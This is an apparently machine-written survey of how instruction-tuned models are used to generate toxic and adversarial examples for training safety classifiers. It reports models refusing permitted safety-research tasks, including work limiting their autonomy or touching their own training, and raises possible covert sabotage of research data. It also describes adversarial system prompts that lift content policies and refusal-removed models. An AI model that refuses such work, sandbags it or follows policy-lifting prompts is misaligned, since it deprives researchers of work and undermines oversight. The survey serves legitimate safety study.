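# Generating adversarial and training data for AI safety with instruction-tuned language models

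## Instruction tuning and the shortage of harmful examples

Safety teams at AI companies and universities use language models to write harmful text and attack prompts. They use these examples to test other models, to train the filters around those models, and to train the models themselves to resist attacks. Models that follow instructions are well suited to this because a researcher can describe the example that is missing. But developers usually also train such models to turn down requests for harmful text, so the models best able to write these examples often refuse.

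### From base model to assistant

Every large language model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. They adjust its parameters Θ to make each token more probable given the k tokens before it, maximising the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ) over the whole text. Developers try to remove hate speech from the text first, with mixed results, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A base model has therefore been trained on a fair amount of abuse and can continue it as readily as it continues a recipe. It is much less reliable at following requests. Given a question, it may add more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists.

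Instruction tuning is the further training that teaches a base model to do what a request asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with a model called InstructGPT, which they built from the base model GPT-3 in three steps:

1. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
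2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The model answered some 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later developers have kept the overall design but changed parts of it. Some take the ratings from another AI model, and some use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

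Safety training is the part of later training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or soften its answers to them. People often confuse it with instruction tuning because both use example answers and ratings. In safety training, the example answer to a harmful request is a refusal or a careful partial reply, and such answers get high ratings.

A developer can tune a model to follow instructions without training it to refuse harmful requests. *TuCo* (2025), a study of what fine-tuning contributes to a model's answers, reports that the open models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma had safety data in their training mix, while Mistral and Vicuna were tuned only to follow instructions. Zephyr-Gemma's developers trained it on preference ratings, but the samples were chosen for helpfulness and not for harmlessness, so a ratings stage is not evidence that a model has learned to refuse. *Patching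 LLM Like Software* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison between a model tuned on ordinary, benign instructions and one tuned on refusals of unsafe requests. The first tended to comply with unsafe requests, and the second served as the reference for safe behaviour. *DataRx* (2026) starts from earlier evidence that general instruction tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data contain nothing explicitly harmful.

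Large laboratories keep helpful-only models, which have learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, and normally do not release them. Anthropic, for example, has a helpful-only model play a human attacker when testing the safeguards on its Claude models.

### Why safety work needs harmful examples

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless and can block them. To learn the difference, it needs training examples of both. The classifier in *SafeThinker* (2026) is typical, with 6,000 ordinary instructions and conversations and 4,950 harmful queries in its training data. Such a classifier misses unfamiliar kinds of harm when it has too few harmful examples, and starts to block people who merely mention a sensitive subject when it has too few harmless ones.

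Tests need more difficult harmful examples. Red teams, which attack a system to find its faults before others do, soon use up the easy attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes the company's standard tests for disallowed content as "relatively saturated". Recent models passed nearly everything, so the scores no longer separated a good model from a better one. OpenAI built a replacement around cases that its existing models still handled badly. It also dropped two older tests that recent models had saturated. Both tested for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email.

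Developers also use harmful examples to train the target model, the model under attack. Models get better at resisting attacks included in their training, and the choice of attacks matters a good deal. *DataRx* first mixed publicly available safety data at random into a fine-tuning set, and the benefit varied widely between datasets. Examples aimed at the particular model's weaknesses gave a stronger correction. Developers therefore want examples that the model still gets wrong, which become scarcer as it improves.

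### The scarcity paradox

Human collection gave safety teams examples of real abuse from users and inventive attacks from paid testers, but it did not scale. For example, Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on 11 candidate breaks.

Safety training makes a model's own failures harder to collect as training data. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi et al., 2026) calls this a paradox: as models become safer, their natural failures become too rare to train the next generation of classifiers, which need varied examples of those failures.

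In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model answered harmful test requests without assisting the harm 99.53% of the time on the company's consumer website and 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt. At those rates, a team that wanted 1,000 harmful answers would have to write and send about 213,000 harmful requests in the first setting or about 19,000 in the second. The answers also would not be a representative sample of harm. Anthropic grades conservatively, and many of the answers it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use but contained too much practical detail. A classifier trained on them would be skewed toward this mild and unusual kind of failure.

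Preference training runs into the same shortage. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the model answers each harmful prompt three times, and the prompt yields a training pair when the answers include both a refusal and an unsafe reply. If every answer is one or the other, and each is unsafe with independent probability p, the chance of getting both is 3p(1 − p). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe-answer rates on one set of harmful requests of 39.0% for the OLMo 3 base model and 3.9% for the finished assistant. With these rates as p, about 71% of prompts would yield a pair for the base model and 11% for the assistant. Real models would probably yield fewer pairs, since their failures cluster on a few prompts and the others get three refusals.

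Existing instruction-tuning data contain few harmful examples. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) ran a safety classifier over two public collections, Tulu and SmolTalk, and it flagged 2.6% and 0.9% of the samples, respectively. Even these percentages overstate the supply, because one of the flagged examples shown in the paper is an assistant giving apparently well-meant medical advice.

The shortage affects some developers more than others. A company with heavy traffic still sees many failures even when the failure rate is low, and OpenAI modelled its harder tests on difficult conversations from its own service. University groups and small firms have no such traffic. They can collect abusive text written by people from the web, where it is plentiful, but an angry forum post reads quite differently from the fluent, polite but harmful answers that a chatbot's safety classifier has to recognise.

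### What a generator can supply

The remaining option is to have a model, called the generator, write the missing examples. Adding its output, or rewritten versions of existing examples, to a training set is called augmentation. "Generating harmful data" can refer to three different products, and a good example of one may be useless as another.

A hypothetical gardening forum forbids members from insulting each other. It uses a classifier to screen posts and an assistant to help members write them.

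For the classifier, the generator writes harmful posts such as "Anyone who grows tomatoes this badly should be ashamed to show them", labelled *insult*. It might also write "My own tomatoes are a disgrace this year", labelled *harmless*, so that the classifier does not learn to treat every harsh word about tomatoes as abuse. The label needs to be right, and the post needs to resemble what members really write.

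An attack prompt is an input written to make a target model break its rules. In this case it might be a request for a line of dialogue in which one fictional gardener humiliates another, from a member who means to post the line under a neighbour's photograph. The request need not contain a rude word, so a classifier trained only on insulting posts would probably pass it. If the target model writes something kinder instead, the attack has failed, however clever the prompt looks. *DART* (2026) credits Perez and colleagues with showing in 2022 that language models can find such prompts automatically.

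**Safe answers to harmful requests.** When a member asks outright for an insult, the generator writes the reply the assistant should give, declining and offering to help the member explain what went wrong with the tomatoes. Developers use such replies as example answers in safety training, or as the preferred response in a preference pair, with an insulting reply as the rejected one.

Training on safe answers can cause over-refusal, which is refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, if all the short requests in the training set are harmful, the assistant may learn to refuse short requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* describes safety data that paired short task requests almost only with refusals. To avoid over-refusal, the paper uses a language model to rewrite short training prompts into harmless requests of the same form, keeping the sensitive wording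 where it still sounds natural.

### Scoring toxicity and scoring classifiers

Most research on generated abuse measures toxicity with an automatic classifier, which gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The researcher picks a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. For years the usual choice was Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and several other attributes. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun an old experiment with the same classifier.

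Papers always define "toxic" by a scorer and a cut-off, and the cut-off can be relative. Deshpande and colleagues took texts from a large public collection and labelled those at or above the 60th percentile of toxicity scores as toxic and those at or below the 40th as non-toxic, leaving out the middle fifth. This gives two clearly separated groups for training, but a text in the toxic group is only known to have scored higher than most of the collection.

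Four more measures show how well a classifier's output matches labels that people accept as correct. Suppose the gardening forum's classifier scores ten posts. The four real insults get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six harmless posts get 0.7, 0.55, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags five posts, three of them insults.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are insults: 3/5, or 0.60.
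- Recall is the share of insults that it flags: 3/4, or 0.75.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen insult scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless post. There are 24 such pairs, and the insult wins 21 of them, so AUROC is 0.875. A classifier that guessed at random would get 0.5.

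When the threshold is moved to 0.75, the classifier flags only the two worst insults. Precision rises to 1.0 and recall falls to 0.5, but F1 is still 0.67. Moderators who want to avoid false alarms would choose a different threshold from moderators who need to catch every insult, yet F1 is the same at both settings. AUROC is also unchanged because the ranking of the posts is the same.

Precision also depends on how common insults are, which matters a great deal when researchers test on balanced sets, as Deshpande and colleagues did with 200 examples per concept. At the 0.5 threshold, the forum's classifier catches three quarters of insults and wrongly flags a third of harmless posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts are insults, it will flag 75 insults and 3,300 harmless posts. Precision drops from 60% to about 2%, while recall and AUROC don't change.

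## How instruction tuning changes willingness to write harmful text

Suppose the gardening forum wants more insults for its classifier and tries generating them with an instruction-tuned model. Its researchers can measure the model's default toxicity by giving it the first half of a forum post and checking whether it finishes the post abusively. They can measure its toxicity on request by asking it for an insult and scoring how insulting the answer is. They can also measure its refusal rate by counting how often it declines to write anything. Training can move these three measures in different directions, so if the forum knows only that a tuned model is "less toxic", it can't tell whether the model would be a worse generator.

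Many published scores combine toxicity and refusal. Suppose a model refuses a share r of requests, and a share t of its other answers are toxic. A refusal nearly always scores as harmless, so the toxic share of all outputs is (1 − r) × t. A model that refuses nine requests in ten and writes a convincing insult on the tenth gets 10%, and so does a model that never refuses but writes a convincing insult only one time in ten. The forum could use the first model if it had a helpful-only version, but could do little with the second.

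### Following instructions in both directions

Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT and its base model, GPT-3, continue unfinished sentences from the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts, then scored the continuations with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. When the prompt also asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models produced about as many toxic outputs as each other. When the prompt asked for a toxic answer, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Human raters judged continuations of 1,729 prompts with and without the respectful instruction, and their ratings agreed with the classifier's.

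This is what one would expect from a model that has learned to follow instructions. A base model treats "be respectful" as just more text to continue. The phrase makes polite text somewhat more likely, because polite text tends to follow such words, but the unfinished sentence also influences the output. Instruction tuning gives the request much more control over what follows. The output becomes more polite when the request is for politeness and nastier when it is for abuse, but without a request the model has no new instruction to follow.

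The training also rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when the user asked for something potentially harmful. They prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on such rankings will tend to score a harmful answer highly if the user asked for one. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work, partly because they thought that whether a text is harmful depends on how it is used. Their example of a good use for toxic output was adding it to a toxicity classifier's training data to make the classifier more accurate.

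Ouyang and colleagues found that the least toxic model in their human ratings was an intermediate version that had only imitated the contractors' example answers. Its continuations also fitted the prompts worst, and the raters liked them least. The researchers suspected that many were very short or degenerate, and a model can get a good toxicity score by writing hardly anything.

By 2023 OpenAI's models had learned to refuse some requests, but changing their instructions still had a large effect on how readily they wrote harmful text. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3 with the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study generated 25 continuations of each of 1,200 toxic and 1,200 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The newer models ran under one of two system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer sets before the conversation.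 The benign prompt called the model a helpful assistant, and the adversarial one released it from its content policy and stated a preference for rude language. The table gives the share of prompts that drew at least one continuation with a Perspective API score of 0.5 or more.

| Model | System prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | none | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | benign | 32% | 1.2% |
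| GPT-4 | benign | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | adversarial | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | adversarial | 100% | 100% |

This is close to a worst-case measure because each prompt gets 25 tries. If GPT-4 had the same chance q of producing a toxic continuation on every try for every toxic prompt, then 1 − (1 − q)²⁵ = 0.31, which gives a q of about 1.5%. The true share of toxic continuations is higher if the failures cluster on certain prompts, as they probably do, but it could still be far below 31%. The table has no row for GPT-3 under adversarial instructions, so it cannot show how much of the jump to 100% comes from tuning. The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence of tuning's effect because it gave both models the same instructions.

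GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 and also more toxic under adversarial instructions. Its worst continuation for each non-toxic prompt scored 0.91 for toxicity on average, compared with 0.76 for GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 followed the instructions more precisely. They also tried 33 adversarial system prompts and found that plain instructions to be offensive worked better on average than role-play or disguised tasks. This fits their explanation, since plain instructions are the easiest to follow.

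Refusals can make a model look safer as prompts become more toxic. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate new, more toxic prompts. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for every new prompt, as it had for every prompt in the original toxic set. But under the benign system prompt, GPT-4's rate fell from 31% on the original set to 19% on the prompts that GPT-4 had written, and GPT-3.5's fell from 32% to 13%. They suggest that the more toxic prompts triggered more refusals, which would mean that r in the formula rose enough to outweigh any rise in t.

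### Base and tuned versions of open models

OpenAI's models are closed, so outsiders cannot compare one version with another at will. For several open models, developers publish both the base model and the tuned one. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, used these pairs to measure toxicity by default. They assembled 2,400 prompts:

- 1,000 drawn at random from RealToxicityPrompts
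- 1,000 from the same collection with a severe toxicity score above 0.75
- 400 on race, gender, age and religion, with 100 on each

Each model wrote up to 50 tokens per prompt and always chose the most likely next token. A hate speech classifier built on the RoBERTa language model then scored the output, and anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. The classifier detects "abusive speech targeting specific group characteristics", which is narrower than Perspective API's definition and excludes personal insults unrelated to those characteristics.

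| Model | Base | Tuned by its developer | After further tuning on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' own tuning lowered the share of toxic outputs in all four pairs, and a Bayesian comparison of the underlying scores showed a credible difference each time. The share fell from 7.8% to 4.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.6% to 0.6% for Gemma-2-2B. Most of the improvement came from the severe prompts, where Gemma-2-2B's share fell from 10.4% to 1.1%.

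For some groups of prompts, the rate was higher after tuning. The chat version of Llama-2 did worse than its base model on gender prompts (15% against 7%) and slightly worse on race and random prompts. The tuned version of Llama-3.1 did worse on religion (9% against 4%). With 100 prompts in each group, the gender and religion differences are only eight and five outputs, and chance could easily account for either. Still, a lower overall rate does not guarantee a lower rate for every group.

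These comparisons also do not isolate instruction tuning, because the developers' tuning of these models included safety data as well.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to mirror a hostile prompt, sometimes with toxicity probabilities above 98%. In some cases the probability dropped by more than 30% in the instruct versions, although both still produced some toxic text. The *TuCo* study lists Mistral among the models that developers tuned only to follow instructions. If that is true of the version tested here, the results suggest that some of the improvement comes from learning to reply as an assistant rather than from training to avoid harm. A base model is apt to continue an angry message in the same voice instead of answering it.

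In an earlier experiment, *Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Jain, Saifullah and colleagues, 2023) found no such improvement from instruction tuning on average across six models. Jain and colleagues added swear words to the end of Wikipedia sentences and used a fixed list of profanities to check whether the model swore back. The choice of tuning data did seem to matter. MPT-Instruct swore less than its base model, and Jain and colleagues suspect this is because its training data included Anthropic's examples of helpful and harmless answers. WizardLM, whose developers used an uncensored collection of chatbot conversations, swore more than a model trained on the filtered version of the same collection. A word list misses abuse that contains no swearing, so these results are only weak evidence about hate speech.

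The choice of prompts and classifier can affect a measured toxicity rate more than the choice of model. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of mostly implicit hate speech, and found that 33.7% to 39.5% of responses were toxic, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate, although it scored 4.1% in the test by Hawkins and colleagues. Choosing or ruling out a generator by its published toxicity rate therefore requires knowing which prompts were used.

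### Harmless data that brings toxicity back

The last column of the table shows results after Hawkins and colleagues briefly trained the finished models further on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that Databricks published to improve instruction following. Dolly covers tasks such as answering questions and writing summaries, and contains no intentionally toxic text. The researchers made one pass through the data with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training needed only one modest GPU on Google Colab.

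Gemma-2-2B's toxic share rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, which nearly cancelled the developer's improvement. Gemma-2B ended up much more toxic than its base model. Every other model except Llama-2 also became credibly more toxic.

Hawkins and colleagues suggested two explanations. A model might forget its safety training, in which case its toxicity should move back towards that of the base model. Or it might learn the patterns in the new data, in which case different models trained on Dolly should end up with similar rates. They left the test to future work, but their results fit the second explanation somewhat better. The six models' toxicity rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the extra training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it. Forgetting alone would not explain why Gemma-2B ended up nearly four percentage points above its base model. The evidence is thin, though, because the base models' rates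 lie between 5.0% and 9.2%, so the two explanations predict similar results for most of the models.

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the model that swore least was Dolly-V2, which Databricks made by training a base model on the same Dolly dataset. Training on Dolly was therefore associated with low toxicity when applied to a base model, and with higher toxicity when applied to a model that its developer had already safety-trained. The two teams measured different things, but the pattern makes sense if training on Dolly moves toxicity towards a middling level, whether it starts high or low.

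Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, looked at refusals as well as toxicity. They trained two small models that they describe as instruction-tuned, from the Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, on Dolly or a similar dataset, Alpaca, after removing any safety-related questions. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it substantially helped with. The share rose considerably in every case.

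The researchers also tested whether the training process itself makes a model fulfill more unsafe requests. They had one of the models answer all the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers using the same procedure. The share of unsafe requests it fulfilled rose far less than with the datasets' original answers, and it fell slightly after one pass through the Dolly questions. The increase therefore seems to come mainly from training on answers that differ from what the model would have written.

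The size of the effect is hard to measure precisely. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds, which change only accidental details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another, trained the same way with a different seed, fulfilled 82%. Many papers in this area train each model only once, so a difference of a few points between two of their models may be noise.

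Fraser and colleagues also scored the toxicity of the answers to hate speech requests, excluding refusals, which is their most useful measurement for anyone building a generator. For Mistral, further training raised both the average toxicity and the most extreme scores. For Llama, the share of fulfilled requests rose, but the average toxicity of the answers changed much less. In one case, the automatic judge counted a Llama answer as fulfilling the request even though the text was essentially harmless. A model can therefore become much more willing to write hate speech without becoming much better at it (in the terms used above, r can fall while t stays the same).

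Models that volunteers have altered show the same separation. Hawkins and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-2B whose maker had tried to remove its refusals. Only 0.8% of its continuations were toxic, against 0.6% for the official version. For Llama-2, the figures were 10.0% for an "uncensored" version and 6.3% for the official one. Removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it abusive when nobody asks for abuse. But the altered Gemma's low score is weak evidence of what it would write on request.

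### Refusals to clean up abusive text

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse work that would reduce harm, such as detoxification, which means rewriting an abusive message to remove the abuse but keep its point. A gardening forum might want this for a post that gives sound advice about overwatering but is rude. Detoxification is also a convenient way to produce training data for a classifier, because each original and its rewrite provide a harmful and a harmless text on the same subject.

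Researchers can easily miss this failure if they score only toxicity. In *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) asked several instruction-tuned models to detoxify messages from a range of online platforms. A classifier judged 97.9% of the outputs from Llama-2's chat version to be non-toxic, but their similarity in meaning to the original messages was only 20.5 on a scale up to 100. A Llama-2 model that Khondaker and colleagues had trained for the task produced 95.9% non-toxic outputs with a similarity of 58.1. The chat model had often replied with a general apology about inappropriate language, which passed the toxicity test but contained none of the original message.

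Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) measured false refusals across nine models and three English datasets in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*. They call a refusal false when the model declines an acceptable instruction to rewrite text, however hateful the text is. They also counted rewrites that came with unrequested moral advice, since a platform could not publish those as is. The rates ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on one dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on another. Larger models did not consistently have lower rates.

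The refusals fell unevenly on the groups that the hate speech attacked. Im and colleagues calculated a bias ratio for each kind of target:

R = (category's share of false refusals) / (category's share of the original data)

A ratio of 1 means that models refuse the category about as often as the rest. Averaged over models and datasets, the ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideologies and 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model refused 10% of the material overall, it would refuse about 16% of abuse about nationality and 8% of abuse about gender or sex. The tool would therefore fail more often to rewrite abuse that targets people for their nationality or religion. A training set built from the successful rewrites would have too few examples about these groups, and a classifier trained on it might protect them less well.

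Swear words were a poor predictor of which texts the models refused. In HateXplain, the dataset with the highest refusal rates, only about a fifth of the refused texts contained any. Im and colleagues think the models react to the many explicit names for social groups in that dataset. Refused texts also tended to be more toxic than average, so harsher abuse against some groups may partly explain why refusal rates differ between groups. The published ratios do not separate the effect of group names from that of toxicity.

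Another model, Phi-4, judged the refusals and labelled the groups. On a sample of 200 outputs, it agreed with the two human annotators 83.5% of the time or slightly more, while the humans agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. Phi-4's labels are good enough to trust the broad ranking, but probably not to distinguish a ratio of 1.36 from one of 1.30.

Language made an even bigger difference. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish messages, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues attribute the low Chinese rate to safety training that centres on English, which often leaves models unable to recognise harmful Chinese text. The low rate therefore need not mean that models are better at detoxifying Chinese. The datasets also differ in content across languages, so subject matter may explain some of the difference. Teams generating data in several languages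 should measure refusals in each one.

### Open-weight and closed models in 2026

Refusal rates on misuse requests now differ widely between models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which the data company Scale tested six models on 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks. People wrote all the requests, which covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged the responses and recorded a violation when a response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

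The worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), produced violations on about 810 requests, or 44%. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. Two years after Hawkins and colleagues compared a base model with its tuned version, tuned models can differ from each other on this kind of test by far more than those two versions did.

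A model can avoid a violation by refusing, by giving harmless advice, or by trying to help and producing something too vague to use, so these numbers are not refusal rates. A weak model might do well for the last reason. The requests also included deliberate tactics for getting round refusals, so the 44% reflects both willingness to help and susceptibility to pressure. Because all the requests were for misuse, a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

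Oathout and colleagues' scoring method also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because most people who ask a model about security are developers, students or defenders, and defenders need many of the same tools as attackers. Graders rate the request before they see the response, because a harmless response can make a bad request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. For example, supplying a working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

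The 44% is some evidence that an open-weight generator will comply more often, which could be a reason for a safety team to choose one, but it comes from one model's responses to requests for attack code. Writing insults for a forum classifier is a much milder request, so a closed model that refuses nearly all the cyber requests might write the insults readily. A model that writes attack code might also refuse to write insults, since developers set their rules for hate speech and cyberattacks separately.

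### Refusals to help safety researchers

Models sometimes refuse to help AI safety researchers even when the researchers aren't asking for abusive text. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for sabotage by four models working as research assistants. The institute placed the models in a simulated version of Anthropic and asked them to help study or change an AI model's behaviour. Some tasks involved generating synthetic training data. The institute found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help.

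The purpose of the research mattered most. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus preview both often declined work that would make a model less autonomous, or that contributed directly to their own training or deployment. These refusals differ from refusals to write hate speech because the requested material might contain nothing offensive. For example, a model could refuse to write examples that teach a model not to resist being switched off. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer made little difference to Sonnet 4.5 and slightly reduced refusals by the Opus preview.

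Real refusal rates may be lower than the simulation suggests. Another model, instructed to look for misalignment, played the user and sometimes made an ordinary task sound worse than it was. In one case, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one to teach models to do students' homework instead of helping them learn. Souly and colleagues had to write gentler versions of the general research tasks to reduce this effect. Both Claude models also date from 2025.

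A model that pretended to cooperate but deliberately wrote poor examples would damage a dataset more than one that openly refused, because refusals are easy to count, while the team might train on the poor examples. The institute's automatic grader flagged some transcripts as possible sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms. The institute's researchers caution that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident it would not be caught.

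Whether more recent models refuse seems to depend on the value of the research. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a November study of models from five developers, included requests for experiments that might put AI systems into distress-like states. When the user said that one such experiment was not for research, refusal rates rose from 15–17% to 51% for Claude Opus and from 13–18% to 55% for Kimi. In the two settings the researchers considered most valuable for safety, only Kimi refused or redirected any requests, and it did so less than 1% of the time.

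These results are encouraging for safety teams, although the researchers themselves decided which settings were valuable, and the requests were for experiments, not harmful text. The results also show that a few words about purpose can triple a refusal rate. A model usually cannot check the stated purpose, so a developer who gives it a lot of weight also makes the model easier for attackers to use. A team comparing generators should therefore measure refusals with the wording it will actually use, including any explanation of why it wants the data.

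## Choosing a model to generate the data

The gardening forum now has to pick a generator. It could prompt an ordinary safety-trained assistant, use a helpful-only model, fine-tune an open model on real abuse, or steer a model's internal state while it writes. It could also train a small generator of its own and have a large model supply only harmless text. Researchers have tested most of these options by training a classifier on the output and scoring the classifier. No type of generator is best in every case, and the differences are often small. The choice depends mostly on what the forum wants to detect, which models it can get, and how many real examples it already has.

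### Prompting an existing model

An ordinary safety-trained model is the easiest place to start, because the forum needs only an account with a provider and can describe the missing example in words. Models vary widely in their compliance rate, the share of requests they answer rather than refuse. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for hate speech and got rates from 12.3% to 99.2%.

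If a model answers 12.3% of requests, a team has to send about eight requests for each answer, which is affordable because each request costs little. The bigger problem is that the model may refuse more often for some groups targeted by abuse than for others, as Im and colleagues found for detoxification. If so, sending more requests will not fix the resulting imbalance in the dataset.

Generated examples can also be too mild to help. In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) had several models write toxic examples for four hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on a mixture of real and generated text. With examples from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the average F1 on hateful text was 42.7, compared with 44.0 without generated text. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training made the examples fluent but diluted.

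The choice of open model matters a great deal. *ToxiLab* (2024) compared how well six families of open models generate hate speech. At least 85% of the examples from Mistral and Vicuna were valid, against at most 30% for Falcon and at most 10% for Llama and Bloom. Gemma refused altogether. But when asked for hostile text about politics, every model succeeded at least half the time, so the failures were mostly specific to hate speech.

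The *TuCo* study noted that Mistral and Vicuna were trained only to follow instructions. They are therefore the closest thing to a helpful-only model that most people outside AI labs can get, which is why they did well here.

A laboratory's own helpful-only model should be better still, because it follows instructions better and rarely refuses. None of the studies in this section tested such a model, so this expectation is based on how developers train it. It would also be the most dangerous generator to have leaked or stolen, because it would help with a weapon as readily as with an insult. Volunteers publish open models with the refusals removed, which are easier for researchers to obtain, but also for people who want to do harm.

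### Fine-tuning on real toxic text

Fine-tuning can reduce refusals and teach the model to write like abusive people on the platform. But it requires the model's weights, some GPU time and usually thousands of labelled examples, and a team with that many examples already has much of the data it wanted to generate.

*ToxiLab* fine-tuned Mistral with LoRA on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts. It then used each version of the model to generate new harmful examples, and trained a small classifier on these examples and real data. The table gives the classifier's F1 on separate test texts, with the fine-tuned versions trained for five epochs.

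| Source of the generated examples | Hate speech | Sexual content | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.700 | 0.560 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.628 | 0.591 or 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.583 |
| Mistral, tuned on that category only | 0.590 | 0.755 | – | – |
| Mistral, tuned on hate, sex and violence | 0.672 | 0.835 | 0.713 | 0.541 |

(The paper gives two different figures for GPT-4 on sexual content.)

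Fine-tuning on hate speech alone produced worse training data than prompting the same model, but fine-tuning on three categories produced better data for all three than prompting did. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same number of examples, so the improvement seems to come from the wider range of material. That gain did not extend to self-harm, which the three-category mixture left out. Adding harmful examples written by GPT to the mixture raised F1 on self-harm to 0.788.

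The fine-tuned models also repeated themselves, reproduced phrases they had apparently memorised, and sometimes wrote random characters. One wrote, "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite." The main results include no classifier trained without generated text, so they rank the generators but do not show that any of them improved on the real data alone.

Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt (2025), in *AugmenToxic*, gave the generator the narrower job of paraphrasing real toxic comments. This keeps the subject and tone of things people have written, though the variety can't go far beyond the originals. They first fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a small instruction-tuned model, on pairs of harmless sentences with the same meaning. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with two terms in the reward:

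- a bonus when Perspective API gave the paraphrase a high toxicity score
- a penalty when the model's word probabilities drifted too far from those of the original paraphraser, which discourages strange text that scores well but that nobody would post

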